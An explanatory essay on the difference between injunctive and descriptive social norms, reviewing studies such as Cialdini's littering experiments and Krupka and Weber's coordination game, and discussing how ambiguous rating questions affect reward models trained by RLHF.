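# Asking Human Raters What Should Be Done or What Is Usually Done: Injunctive and Descriptive Norms in AI Training

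## Two kinds of social norm, and where raters come in

Developers of AI systems pay people, called raters, annotators or labelers, to compare and score what those systems write, and then train the systems further on the results. A rater choosing between two answers may be asking what someone should do in the situation, what people usually do there, which answer they like, or which answer they expect others to approve of. Social psychologists have long distinguished between a group's shared standard of what one should do, which they call an injunctive norm, and its common practice, which they call a descriptive norm. The difference matters in AI training because the record of a choice shows only which answer the rater picked, not which question the rater had in mind.

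Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to write a reference for an intern who was punctual and pleasant but made a fair number of mistakes and needed close supervision. The assistant writes two drafts. One ranks the intern among the most gifted people the manager has ever worked with. The other praises the intern's punctuality and good humor, mentions that the intern was still learning to check finished work, and recommends a job with some guidance. Suppose that managers in this trade usually send glowing letters, whatever the intern was like.

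A rater asked "which letter should the manager send?" may well pick the accurate draft. Asked "which letter would most managers send?", the same rater will pick the glowing one, without contradiction. If the question is vaguer, such as "which response is better?", the rater could pick either. Usual practice can also be a reason for an answer about what should happen. If every letter is glowing, an employer may read an accurate one as a warning, so a kind rater may conclude that this manager should exaggerate too. That is still a judgment about what the manager should do, although it rests on a belief about what others do.

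### Five terms

An injunctive norm is what people in a group jointly regard as what one should or should not do in a situation. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental methods*, a review of how economists measure norms, note that most definitions include common knowledge or joint recognition of the standard. If a thousand managers each privately disapprove of inflated letters but don't know that the others do too, they do not yet have an injunctive norm against them. A descriptive norm is what people believe the members of a group usually do in a situation. This belief about conduct can be mistaken. For example, managers may write more honest letters than their reputation suggests.

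The remaining three terms describe one person's beliefs. A personal normative belief is what an individual thinks one should do, whatever others think. A normative expectation is an individual's belief about what others think one should do, so it is a second-order belief, or a belief about beliefs. An empirical expectation is an individual's belief about what others actually do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri classifies all three in *Norms in the Wild* (2016) by whether they are evaluative and whether they concern other people. The table adds the two group-level terms and applies all five to the intern's letter.

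| Term | Acts or approval? | Own view or belief about others? | A question that asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal normative belief | Approval | The person's own view | Do you think the manager should send the accurate letter? |
| Normative expectation | Approval | One person's belief about others | Do you think other managers believe one should send it? |
| Empirical expectation | Acts | One person's belief about others | Which letter do you think other managers send? |
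| Injunctive norm | Approval | A view that the group holds jointly | Which letter do managers here agree that one should send? |
| Descriptive norm | Acts | A belief about the group's usual conduct | Which letter do people take to be the usual one here? |

Authors draw these distinctions slightly differently. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) uses "injunctive norm" for what we think other people approve or disapprove of, which is listed in the table as a normative expectation. The gap between what a group's members approve of and what they think others approve of is small when they judge one another correctly, but sometimes they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only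 half of other landlords would. In the extreme case, which researchers call pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a norm and wrongly believe that most others support it.

Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, add that a norm covers every possible act, including those that break it. For the intern's letter, these might include the glowing draft, the accurate draft, a vague note that confirms the dates of employment, and a refusal to write anything. Two offices could agree that accuracy is best but differ sharply on how bad it is to inflate a letter, so a manager who does so would face little reaction in one and strong disapproval in the other. A comparison of two drafts captures little of this. To measure the full range, economists use other tools, such as a coordination game by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber that pays people for matching the most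 common appropriateness rating.

Everyday words such as "should" and "prefer" make the categories harder to separate. "Should" can be prudential or moral, a distinction Bicchieri draws within personal normative beliefs. One rater may think the manager should send the accurate letter because inflated praise is dishonest, and another because an employer who discovers the exaggeration will stop trusting the manager. In *Norms in the Wild*, preferring an option means being disposed to choose it, all things considered, which differs from liking it. Someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it prefers vanilla. Similarly, a rater can enjoy the glowing letter more and still choose the accurate one, so an instruction to pick "the response you prefer" doesn't make clear whether the developer wants the response the rater likes more or the one the rater would choose.

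The two kinds of norm also influence people in different ways, and often together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Bicchieri's theory, people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform on condition that others conform and think one ought to. Such a manager would gladly write honest references if they expected colleagues to do the same and approve of it. If either expectation disappeared, the manager would go back to superlatives, even though their personal convictions hadn't changed.

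### Litter and petrified wood

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), by Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, gave the distinction much of its present form. Critics within social psychology had complained that "norm" was a vague and often contradictory idea, of little use for predicting behavior. Cialdini and colleagues replied that the word had two meanings. A descriptive norm motivates people by offering evidence about what is likely to work ("if everyone is doing it, it must be sensible"), whereas an injunctive norm motivates them through the prospect of social approval or disapproval. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of. Cialdini and colleagues also claimed that a norm steers behavior mainly when a person is focused on it, so drawing attention to one kind of norm should shift behavior only in the direction of that norm.

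Their first experiment took place in a hospital parking garage, with 139 visitors walking back to their cars. To set the descriptive norm, the researchers either covered the floor with handbills, candy wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups or cleared it completely. On the way, each visitor met a stranger working for the researchers. Half the time the stranger dropped a handbill, drawing the visitor's eye to the floor, and otherwise just walked past. Visitors then found a handbill under their windshield wiper, with no trash can nearby, and a hidden observer noted whether they threw it on the ground.

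Overall, 41% littered in the dirty garage and 11% in the clean one. Attention widened the gap. Among visitors who saw the stranger drop a handbill, 54% littered in the dirty garage and 6% in the clean one, compared with 32% and 14% among those who did not. The drop from 14% to 6% is odd, because simple imitation would predict more littering after seeing someone litter. Neither that drop nor the rise from 32% to 54% was statistically significant on its own, but the widening of the gap was.

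So far the researchers had varied only the descriptive norm, but an accident suggested how to bring in the injunctive one. On a windy day the litter blew into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it there, and almost nobody littered. The researchers then ran a version with 127 visitors in which the garage always held plenty of litter, either scattered or swept into three piles. Swept piles show that many people have littered and that somebody objects. When visitors saw someone drop a handbill, littering rose from 33% to 45% if the litter was scattered and fell from 29% to 18% if it was swept. Neither change was significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

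Cialdini and colleagues raise a rival explanation, that a person who litters beside freshly swept piles looks especially unpleasant and onlookers may simply want to be unlike that person. Their last experiment therefore used no litterer. The researchers left handbills on 259 cars at a public library, and 10% of drivers littered a handbill that asked them not to litter, compared with 25% for one that recommended the local art museum. Littering rates for messages about recycling, turning off lights and voting fell in between, and were lower the more closely people associated those norms with littering. A weakness throughout the series is that the link from attention to behavior is inferred from the pattern of results, because the researchers could not check what visitors to a public garage were attending to. A follow-up, *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (1993), found that focusing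 people on the injunctive norm reduced littering in both clean and littered places, while the effect of a descriptive focus was much less general.

Later work supports some of these findings and casts doubt on others. According to the entry on *A focus theory of normative conduct* in FORRT's catalog of replication attempts, a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues again found less littering in clean places than in littered ones. It did not replicate the claim from the 1990 series that a single piece of litter in a clean place reduces littering, and found the opposite pattern. Cialdini and Jacobson (2021) replied in *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing in replicating* that the new behavioral results fit poorly with much other research on norms and with the replication's own study of psychological processes. In a dissertation that used videos and online participants, Dear-Ferguson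 (2025) found that a sign against littering changed neither what people thought others did nor what they thought others approved of. The evidence is stronger for the difference between clean and littered places. It is much less certain how reliably a small cue can switch a person's attention from one norm to the other, so it is also uncertain whether a stray word in a rating instruction would do so.

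A better-known test took place in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were carrying off more than a ton of fossil wood a month. For *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) put signs at the start of three paths, set out 20 marked pieces of wood along each path for two hours at a time, and counted what was missing. The study covered 2,655 visitors over five weekends. One sign carried a descriptive message, "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park", with pictures of three visitors taking wood. Another carried an injunctive message, "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park", with a picture of a single thief and a red bar across the hand. The share of pieces that disappeared was 7.92% with the descriptive sign and 1.67% with the injunctive one.

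The striking contrast rests on few thefts, 19 pieces out of 240 against 5 out of 300. The statistical tests also treat each piece as a separate observation, although one visitor could have taken several. The contrast also depended on the signs' wording. When they stated the same kinds of norm positively (please leave the wood; the vast majority of visitors have left it), losses were nearly the same, at 5.33% for the injunctive version and 5.00% for the descriptive one. Every path had a sign, so the study cannot show whether news of widespread theft caused additional theft or merely deterred less than a plain request did. Park officials kept their old signs, which stressed how much wood was disappearing, because visitors had told rangers in interviews that such information would make them less likely to steal. If the experiment is right, those visitors misjudged what would influence them,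 which is a reason for some care with any method that relies on people to report which norm they are following.

Messages about norms also don't reliably change behavior in general. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou et al., 2025) pooled 89 studies on health behavior and found a small positive effect that disappeared after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. This weakens the case for campaigns that use such messages more than it weakens the distinction between the two kinds of norm, which requires only that people can hold different beliefs about what is usual and what is right. For example, someone can know that most drivers speed and that most people disapprove of speeding, and still drive as before.

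### From a rater's choice to a trained system

Unlike the littering drivers, who never had to answer a question about norms, raters answer questions all day, and their answers affect a system that many other people will use. Developers usually train on these answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls the dominant method of tuning a model to human preferences. RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned to produce fluent text. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, such as the two letters for the intern, and a rater marks the better one. Developers collect a large number of these comparisons across many prompts.

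No company can pay people to judge every output that a system produces in training, so developers build a substitute. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this stage: a second model, the reward model, learns from the raters' choices and then assesses further outputs in their place. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. To connect these numbers with choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

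P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. When the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% when response A's reward is higher by 1, and to about 88% when it is higher by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

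The formula also works in reverse. If a share p of raters chooses A, the best-fitting difference in reward is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Suppose 80% of raters pick the accurate letter when asked which one the manager should send. Its reward is then higher than the glowing letter's by ln 4, or about 1.39. If only 30% pick it when asked which letter is usual, the difference becomes ln(0.3 / 0.7), or about −0.85, and the glowing letter scores higher. The letters, the raters and their opinions about honesty are the same in both cases. The formula has no term for the question, so training uses either set of answers as evidence of which response is better.

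In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which keeps the text from degenerating into whatever scores highly. Direct Preference Optimization, a newer method, applies the same formula to the language model itself and skips the separate reward model, but it learns from the same comparisons. With either method, the training also affects responses to prompts that raters never saw. A model that has learned to favor glowing references may also write generous performance reviews, if the training treats the two as similar.

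The meaning of the comparisons therefore matters in practice, and published work often leaves it open. Coyne argues that researchers give raters several different roles, generally without defending or even distinguishing them. In some projects, raters implicitly have some authority over how a system should behave because they represent the broader population. Raters also form their own views of the job. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier findings that people often change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to instill a norm they want the system to have. A rater who personally likes the glowing letter might reject it to instill such a norm.

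Agreement rates do not show whether raters were judging what is right or what is normal. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that raters agreed with one another 76% of the time in a group that OpenAI had screened for agreement, and 63% in a group at Anthropic. Disagreements could come from taste, from carelessness, or from raters who were answering different questions and would accept each other's answers if they knew it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of behavioral research in which people interpret the same question differently or answer without having an opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much unstable answers can matter, but not how many of those raters, if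 any, were switching between "should" and "usually".

### Other uses of the word "descriptive"

Readers who come from psychology will find "descriptive" used in several unrelated senses in the literature on data labeling. Some researchers call a label descriptive when it records whether a feature is present ("does this comment contain an insult?") rather than whether the comment breaks a rule. Others use the word for labeling projects that invite raters to give their own subjective views instead of training them to apply a single fixed standard. Neither kind of label measures how common insults are or what commenters usually do.

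Research on prediction uses "descriptive" in yet another sense. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) calls a model descriptive if it captures the choices people actually make, including bluffing and retaliation that they might not endorse. This sense is closer to the psychologists' because it concerns conduct. But a model that predicts conduct is different from a belief about what is usual, and a rater's belief can be wrong.

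From here on, "descriptive" appears only in "descriptive norm", as defined in the table above. An answer to "is this feature present?" is a factual label, and an answer to "does this break the rule?" is a rule-violation label. For example, a rater gives a factual label by reporting that the glowing letter contains a false statement, and a rule-violation label by reporting that it violates a company's honesty policy. Neither label shows whether managers usually write such letters, so a developer would have to ask the rater about that separately.

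## The coordination game that measures what people jointly approve

Researchers who ask people what others approve of have no obvious way to reward careful answers, because there is no record to check them against. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced a way around this problem in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn a bonus if their rating is the one most other participants chose. The aim is to measure an injunctive norm separately from private opinion and common practice. Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, call this arguably the most popular method of its kind in economics.

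### How the game works

Participants read a short description, or vignette, of a person called Individual A who has to choose among several actions. The vignette lists every action available. In the practice example, Individual A notices that someone has left a wallet in a coffee shop, and can take it, ask people nearby whether it is theirs, leave it alone or give it to the manager. Participants rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate.

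They rate the whole list because a norm covers every possible act, as with the letters for the intern. Krupka and Weber write the appropriateness of an action as N(a), a number between −1 and 1. They estimate it by scoring the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and taking the average. The scores are equally spaced for convenience, but Charness and colleagues point out that the answers are only ordered, so the step from "somewhat" to "very" inappropriate need not be as large as the step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate". Krupka and Weber get similar results when they use medians instead.

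The scale has no neutral option because Krupka and Weber worried that people who were unsure how others would answer might all choose the middle, producing agreement that didn't reflect a norm. They chose four categories as a compromise. Fewer categories would miss differences of degree, and more might make matching so hard that participants looked for some other way to do it.

At the end of a session, the researchers draw one situation and one action at random. Anyone whose rating of that action matches the most common rating in the session receives the bonus, which was $5 in Pittsburgh and $10 in Michigan, on top of $7 for showing up. Since any action might be drawn, participants have a reason to rate every action carefully.

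### Why matching should reveal a shared norm

Game theorists call this a pure matching game. Players are paid more for giving the same answer, whichever answer it is. With four possible ratings, everyone can agree about one action in four ways, and about a list of eleven actions in 4^11 ways, or about 4.2 million. If all players expected the others to tick "very appropriate" on every line, each player's best reply would be to do the same.

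The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people solve such problems by looking for a focal point, an answer that stands out because of shared culture or experience, and later experiments confirmed that they do. Krupka and Weber's idea is that the social norm becomes the focal point when the question is about appropriateness. A participant who privately sees nothing wrong with keeping a lost wallet, but knows that most people condemn it, would probably forfeit the bonus by giving a private opinion. "Very inappropriate" is the better answer for this participant and for everyone else who privately shares that view. In the working-paper version, Krupka and Weber (2008) therefore predict that responses will capture jointly recognized perceptions of appropriateness instead of personal ones.

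This prediction depends on people broadly agreeing about which actions are appropriate, and on participants using that agreement when they try to match. The bonus cannot guarantee either condition. *When in Rome* (2022), a later study of the method, also presents the link between norms and focal points as an assumption.

Participants must also understand the task, and the instructions can be ambiguous about whose view to report. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, reprint a version that defines appropriate behavior as what "most people agree" is correct or ethical, but also tells participants to answer truthfully, based on "your opinions" of what is socially appropriate. A participant could reasonably read "your opinions" as a request for a personal view.

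Fallucchi and colleagues explicitly told 1,105 people in the United Kingdom to match the most common rating, then asked which of four statements described the task. The wrong options were to give one's own opinion, to judge what is legal, and to judge how common the behavior is. Only 57% chose correctly when no bonus was offered, and 60% when one was. Some of the errors were probably due to inattention. Everyone saw the right answer before starting the task, so the ratings may be better than these figures suggest.

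### Giving two dollars or taking three

Krupka and Weber applied their method to the dictator game, a standard experiment in which one person, the dictator, divides money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing, and the dictator may give any whole number of dollars. In a version they call "bully", both start with $5, and the dictator may give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions, but the dictator reaches each one by a different act. If people cared only about the final amounts, the two versions would be equivalent.

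The researchers recruited 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan, of whom 107 rated the standard version and 92 the bully version. The participants read about the game but did not play it. The table gives the mean ratings for seven of the eleven divisions.

| Final division (dictator, stranger) | Action in the standard version | Mean rating | Action in the bully version | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
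| $10, $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | Give $1 | −0.64 | Take $4 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | Give $3 | −0.16 | Take $2 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Give or take nothing | 0.93 |
| $0, $10 | Give $10 | 0.18 | Give $5 | 0.04 |

Take the $8/$2 division. In the standard version, 35% of participants rated giving $2 as very inappropriate, 51% as somewhat inappropriate, 10% as somewhat appropriate and 4% as very appropriate. The mean is

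(0.35 × −1) + (0.51 × −1/3) + (0.10 × 1/3) + (0.04 × 1) ≈ −0.447

which differs from the published −0.44 only through rounding. In the bully version, where the dictator reaches the same division by taking $3, the shares were 55%, 40%, 3% and 1%, and the mean was −0.67. The most common answer moved from "somewhat inappropriate" to "very inappropriate". The gap between giving and taking was highly significant for every division from $9/$1 to $6/$4 and marginal for $10/$0. Where the stranger ended up with half or more, the two versions did not differ significantly.

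The row for $8/$2 also shows that about half of the 107 participants missed the most common answer. If all of them had given that answer, the mean would have been exactly −1/3. A mean rating therefore reflects both the shared standard and how well participants could guess it.

### From ratings to behavior

A set of ratings is more convincing as a measure of a norm if it helps to predict what other people do. Krupka and Weber assume that a person cares about money and about appropriateness, and write the value of an action a as

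u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money the person ends up with, V is how much that money is worth to them, N(a) is the mean rating from the matching game, and γ (gamma) is the weight they put on the norm. Someone with a γ of zero always takes the most money.

The formula and the ratings together imply that more dictators will choose the equal split in the bully version, because departing from it lowers the rating more there. Moving from $5/$5 to $8/$2 lowers the rating by 1.60 in the bully version and by 1.31 in the standard version. They also imply that, among dictators who do not split equally, more will keep the full $10 in the bully version, because restraint improves the rating less. Taking $3 instead of $5 in the bully version improves it by 0.23, while giving $2 instead of nothing in the standard version improves it by 0.36.

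For Experiment 2, Krupka and Weber recruited students from large lecture classes who knew nothing about the ratings. The standard version had 52 dictators and the bully version had 54. Each went alone into a hallway, moved dollar bills between two envelopes, and dropped the stranger's envelope into a sealed box, so nobody could tell who had given what.

Leaving out nine dictators who gave away more than half, 8 of 48 (17%) chose the equal split in the standard version and 18 of 49 (37%) in the bully version. Among those who left the stranger less than $5, 16 of 40 (40%) kept everything in the standard version and 16 of 31 (52%) in the bully version. The share of all dictators who left the stranger between $1 and $4 fell from 46% to 28%. Both results went in the predicted direction, but the evidence for the increase in equal splits is stronger. The reported p-value of 0.03 for keeping everything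 comes from a regression that adjusts for class size and groups participants by session. A simple comparison of 16 of 40 with 16 of 31 would not be statistically significant.

To put a price on appropriateness, Krupka and Weber assume that each extra dollar has the same value, β, and estimate both weights from the dictators' choices. They use a conditional logit model, in which people choose an action more often the higher its u is compared with the alternatives. The estimates are 0.656 for β and 1.858 for γ. Going from a very inappropriate action (−1) to a very appropriate one (1) raises N by 2, so its value in money is

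2γ/β = (2 × 1.858) / 0.656 ≈ $5.66

The same weights show how a change of wording can change the dictator's decision. In the standard version, keeping $10 is worth (0.656 × 10) + (1.858 × −0.80), or about 5.07, slightly more than the equal split at about 4.90. In the bully version, keeping $10 is worth about 4.89, slightly less than the equal split at about 5.01, although each choice pays the dictator the same amount in both versions.

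Krupka and Weber then had their participants rate games from earlier experiments whose results had puzzled economists. In one by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, dictators could leave with $10, and the stranger would never learn that there had been anything to share. With this option, average giving fell by about half. Participants in the matching game rated leaving at −0.07, much less inappropriate than keeping the same $10 in the standard game, which they rated at −0.80. In an experiment by John List, dictators had $5 to divide, and some could also take $1 from the stranger. When taking was possible, giving fell, and the rating for giving nothing rose from −0.75 to −0.26.

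Pooling all three experiments gives an estimate of $4.95, which is the source of the claim that people will give up roughly $5 to act appropriately. That figure may not apply in other settings. For List's experiment alone, where the stakes were half as large, the estimate was $2.67, and weights taken from the $10 games overestimated fairness in the $5 game.

The behavioral data also help determine whether participants were judging what people should do or what people usually do, which matters for any rating task. In the standard version, 83% rated the equal split as very appropriate, but only 8 of the 52 dictators chose it, so the ratings would have been very poor forecasts of behavior. Participants could still have been forecasting, since people can be wrong about what others do. But Krupka and Weber also cite a study by Krupka, Leider and Jiang that measured beliefs about behavior directly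 and found that they were not the main influence on the appropriateness ratings.

### Smileys and other focal points

Any feature of the task that stands out could in principle help participants match each other's ratings. In *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020) tried to create such a feature by attaching a face to each of the four ratings, from a dark red frown for "very inappropriate" to a dark green smile for "very appropriate". In some conditions, they made the green smiley slightly larger than the others.

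The researchers first checked that the faces could attract people. In one pilot, 84% said that the enlarged green smiley stood out most. In another, participants earned $2 for choosing the same face as most others, and 88% chose the enlarged smiley. Even when the faces were all the same size, 78% chose the green one, partly because they associated a happy face with winning money.

In the main experiment, 773 online workers in the United States rated gifts in the standard dictator game with no faces, with equal faces or with the enlarged smiley. The faces made no detectable difference to ratings of gifts of up to half the money, but they did change ratings of larger gifts, about which people disagreed more. Without faces, 37% rated giving away the full $10 as very appropriate, compared with 53% with equal faces and 52% with the enlarged smiley. Since equal faces were enough to change the ratings,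 an ordinary decorative scale might have the same effect.

According to Charness and colleagues, a second series of experiments did not reproduce the effect of the faces. The original finding may have been a false positive, or the effect may be too small or too dependent on circumstances to appear reliably. The published article, *The coordinating power of social norms* (Fallucchi and Nosenzo, 2021), covers both series, which involved more than 3,000 people, and concludes that the method is robust, especially where expectations about appropriate behavior are clear.

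Other researchers have tried more natural cues. Charness and colleagues report that Krupka and coauthors (2017) and Lane and coauthors (2023) found no sign that participants coordinated on a well-known law or on information about what others were doing. Aycinena and coauthors tested the neutral option that Krupka and Weber had left out. They rejected the hypothesis that people use it as a focal point, and found evidence that people choose it when they regard an action as neutral. Highlighting one answer on the usual four-point scale did not distort the ratings either. The case for omitting a neutral option is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2013, and omitting it forces participants who think the group is indifferent to pick a side.

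In the newest test, Fallucchi and colleagues put a cue in their vignette, which describes a doctor who ignores a beggar after reading an article that calls doing so "very socially appropriate". The mean rating was 0.288 when participants could earn a bonus for matching and 0.279 when they could not. This difference is not meaningful, so the bonus evidently did not make people rely on the cue. But both groups had read the cue, so comparing them cannot show whether it influenced everyone equally.

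These tests give little reason to worry about stray focal points when a norm is clear. There is less evidence about unclear norms, because most checks on the method have used the dictator game, where nearly everyone recognizes that an equal split is right.

### Which belief the ratings express

Another objection is that participants may differ in how far they follow the game's logic. Someone who reports what others think is appropriate is reporting a normative expectation, which is a second-order belief. But the others are also trying to match, so a more calculating participant will ask what others expect people to think, which is a third-order belief, and could continue to higher orders. Charness and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Huffman and coauthors (2024), who also found signs that participants became confused as the measures grew more complex.

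Suppose the landlords mentioned earlier, who would all rent to an unmarried couple but expect only half of the others to, had to rate a refusal to rent. A landlord going by private opinion might call it inappropriate. One going by what they believe others think could answer either way, because they expect opinion to be evenly split. And one who supposes that other landlords overestimate how many disapprove of such couples might expect "appropriate" to be the most common answer. The researcher sees only a rating on a four-point scale and can't tell from it which reasoning the landlord used.

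Lane and coauthors reply that the instructions repeatedly use the language of social norms, so second-order beliefs should be the most salient, and people who coordinate on whatever is most salient should report them. This is a reasonable guess about what most participants do, but it rests on the wording of the instructions and not on a measurement of how anyone reasoned. Agreement in the dictator game can't confirm it, because where a norm is well known, beliefs of every order lead to the same rating. They lead to different ratings when people misjudge one another, which is when a researcher most needs to know which belief the rating expresses.

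How serious this is depends on what the researcher wants to learn. An injunctive norm requires joint recognition, so some higher-order beliefs are part of the norm, and a rating that draws on them is not necessarily mistaken. The problem is more serious for a researcher who specifically wants to measure normative expectations. Opinion matching avoids the regress by collecting personal opinions first and then paying people to guess them.

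### Whose norm, and how many

If the game measures a shared standard, people with different interests should still give similar ratings. Erkut and colleagues tested this with 114 students at Maastricht University. Thirty-eight only read about the dictator game before rating the dictator's options. The other 76 played it first, half as dictators and half as recipients. Each participant could earn €10 for giving the same rating as a randomly chosen person in the same role, so dictators could have settled on a more lenient standard among themselves.

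Readers, dictators and recipients gave similar ratings. The mean rating for keeping everything was −0.81 among readers, −0.86 among dictators and −0.84 among recipients. For the equal split, the means were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.84. None of the differences between roles was statistically significant, although with 38 people in each group the study could have missed moderate ones. The readers' ratings were also close to those from Pittsburgh and Michigan.

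Private opinions seem less stable. Erkut and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval, in which people who had acted against their own fairness judgments later changed those judgments to fit what they had done. The matching game may offer some protection against this, since a selfish dictator gains nothing by reporting a convenient standard that others won't report. But Charness and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Schmidt and coauthors in which previous experience with the dictator game changed laboratory participants' ratings of that game, though not of everyday situations.

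A stable average can still hide disagreement. In the bully version, 36% rated giving the stranger all of one's $5 as very inappropriate and 38% rated it as very appropriate, yet the mean was close to neutral, at 0.04. Krupka and Weber suggest that people may regard excessive generosity as improper, like a gift that is too expensive. Some participants may have had that standard in mind while others were thinking of one that praises generosity, or they may all have been unsure how a single standard applied.

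The same ambiguity can arise between actions. As Charness and colleagues explain, two peaks in the ratings may mean that one norm allows two actions equally, or that two norms exist side by side. Suppose managers rated the possible letters for the intern, and both the accurate and the glowing draft scored well. They might all find either letter acceptable. Or about half might think accuracy is clearly right and inflation barely tolerable, while the rest think the reverse. Individual answers might not reveal the two camps, because managers earn the bonus by predicting the most common rating. A manager who knows she is in the smaller camp is most likely to earn it by reporting the larger camp's standard.

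It helps to tell participants which group they are matching. The 2008 working paper allows each group to have its own norm, and Krupka and Weber describe a study in which foreign-born students gave different ratings when matching American students than when matching people from their home country. In experiments that Charness and colleagues review, people with different social identities, such as Republicans and Democrats, drew on their own group's standards only when the researchers drew attention to that identity. To find out what managers in one trade approve of, a researcher would therefore need to recruit such managers and tell them that they are matching one another.

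## Other ways to ask, and what payment changes

In the coordination game, managers earn the bonus by reporting the more common standard, so a manager with a minority view has good reason to hide it. Researchers who want to know managers' private views, or what managers expect of one another, have to ask about each belief separately. The methods for doing so differ mainly in what researchers can check an answer against, and therefore in which answers they can pay for.

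### Asking without a bonus

The simplest method is to ask people what they believe and pay everyone the same amount. Plaß calls this the belief survey in *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure* and lists it among the most common ways to measure norms. Depending on the question, it can measure any of the individual beliefs defined earlier. The questions are short and familiar, but respondents lose no money by answering carelessly or to flatter themselves.

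The wording can also make it unclear which belief a survey measures. In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) asked one group of "evaluators" for their own unpaid ratings of how socially appropriate an action was. The instructions defined socially appropriate behavior as behavior that most people agree is correct or ethical. An evaluator who privately saw nothing wrong with keeping all the money could therefore still rate it as inappropriate. Huffman and colleagues distinguish these ratings from personal normative beliefs. Plaß wanted to measure personal beliefs, and so dropped "socially" and asked participants what they "personally believe".

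### Opinion matching

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, combined an unpaid question with a paid one. Participants first answered yes or no to whether dictators should split the money approximately equally, which gives their personal normative belief. They then guessed how many others had said yes, which gives their normative expectation, and earned money if the guess was right. Because the opinions were already on record, participants didn't have to think about what others were guessing, as they might in the coordination game.

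Comparing the two answers shows how accurately people judge what others in their group think. In December 2024, Plaß had 438 people in the United Kingdom divide £2.50 with a stranger and rate a "fair share", in which the stranger got £1 or £1.25. While 59% personally considered a fair share very appropriate, only 39% expected that to be the most common answer. Most of the others expected "somewhat appropriate". They were right that people approved of fair shares but underestimated how strongly. The coordination game would not have shown this, since it collects only one rating from each person.

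Bicchieri and Xiao also used the distinction to find out which belief influences behavior. They shifted dictators' expectations toward fairness or selfishness, and sometimes made what others do conflict with what others think one should do. In those cases, dictators' choices followed what they expected other dictators to do. Once the researchers controlled for that expectation, dictators' beliefs about what others thought one should do had no significant effect. The result fits Bicchieri's theory that people follow a social norm only if they expect others to follow it too.

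It also complicates Krupka and Weber's estimate that people give up about $5 to act appropriately. Their formula includes money and appropriateness but not what a dictator expects others to do. If dictators expect appropriate acts to be common, some of the effect that the formula attributes to appropriateness may come from that expectation.

Opinion matching has several weaknesses. A yes-or-no question about one action gives a coarse picture, and Charness and colleagues warn that it can hide that several actions are acceptable. They also warn of false positives, where the method appears to find a shared norm although people regard all the options as neutral. People also tend to assume that others share their opinions, a bias known as false consensus, which can distort their guesses in the second step. Some of these problems come from the answer format. When Lane and coauthors (2023) used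 the same four-point scale for opinion matching and the coordination game, the two methods gave consistent results.

Asking about one kind of norm may change beliefs about the other. In one version of the experiment, Plaß asked how appropriate a low share was, as well as a fair one. Of these participants, 74% then expected others to give a fair share, compared with 63% of those asked only about the fair share. Plaß suggests that judging the low share made fairness more salient. The reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, although the study had predicted no difference. A two-sided test gives about 0.08, so the effect needs replication.

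### Why usual practice is easier to pay for

Researchers who ask what people usually do can compare the answers with a count. Bicchieri and Xiao asked dictators how many others had split the money roughly equally, and the choices were already on record. Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance* that various payment rules work as long as researchers can objectively measure the behavior. For example, to learn how common managers think glowing references are, a researcher could collect 100 real letters, count the glowing ones, and pay managers whose guesses come close.

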